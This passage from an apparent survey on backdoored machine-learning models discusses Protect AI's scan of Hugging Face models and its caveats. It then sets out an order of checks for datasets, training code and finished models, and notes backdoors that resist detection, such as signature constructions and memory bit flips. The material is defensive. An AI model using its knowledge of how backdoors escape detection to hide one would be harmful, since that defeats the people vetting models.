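Scans of public model libraries don't fill the gap. According to the same survey, a scanner from the security company Protect AI examined 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and reported 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. Those issues appear to include other security problems as well as structural backdoors. One flagged file, SoccerTwos.onnx, is labelled "suspicious", and the survey notes that nobody has publicly shown that the dormant branches in such files can be triggered. Elsewhere the survey calls some of the cases confirmed, which seems too strong. False alarms can also inflate these counts. A scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of clean models would report about 10,000 in every million, even if none had a backdoor.

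### An order of checks

Someone who receives a dataset should first find out who could have altered it and compare it with the publisher's original. They should then inspect samples from each class after the software has cropped and resized them, since some poison appears only then. Next, they should filter the data using the architecture they will train on it. Even if the filter finds nothing, a larger or different network might still learn a backdoor from the same data, so the trained model also needs the checks for finished models.

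Users should get training code from its original maintainers and, before running it, read the loss computation and any file that defines the model. If a trusted version exists, comparing its operations in each training step with those of the code in use can reveal an extra loss, subject to the limits described earlier. These checks don't rule out a compromised runtime, so the finished model still needs testing.

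The easiest check on a finished model is to compare the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, with the one its publisher lists. This reveals changes made after publication but not a backdoor the publisher inserted. The recipient can then rebuild the network from a trusted definition of the architecture and load only the supplied weights. This should remove most structural backdoors, even undetected ones, because the malicious operations are in the discarded definition. If the weights don't fit, the supplied architecture differs from the trusted one and needs closer inspection.

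The weights may still contain a backdoor. Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis as a quick screen and trigger reconstruction to confirm what it finds. The screen is informative only if the detector has worked on models with the same architecture and similar training. Since it can miss backdoors, an important model should go through trigger reconstruction even when the screen finds nothing. The reconstruction should search for both small patches and faint patterns across the whole image. The last step is to compile the model with trusted tools and test the compiled version.

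A model that passes all of these tests could still have a backdoor with a trigger that none of the searches covered. Goldwasser and colleagues' signature construction makes some backdoors practically impossible to find for someone who can only send queries. Test results also apply only to the file as tested. An attacker can add a backdoor later by flipping bits in memory, and further training or a new compiler can also introduce one.
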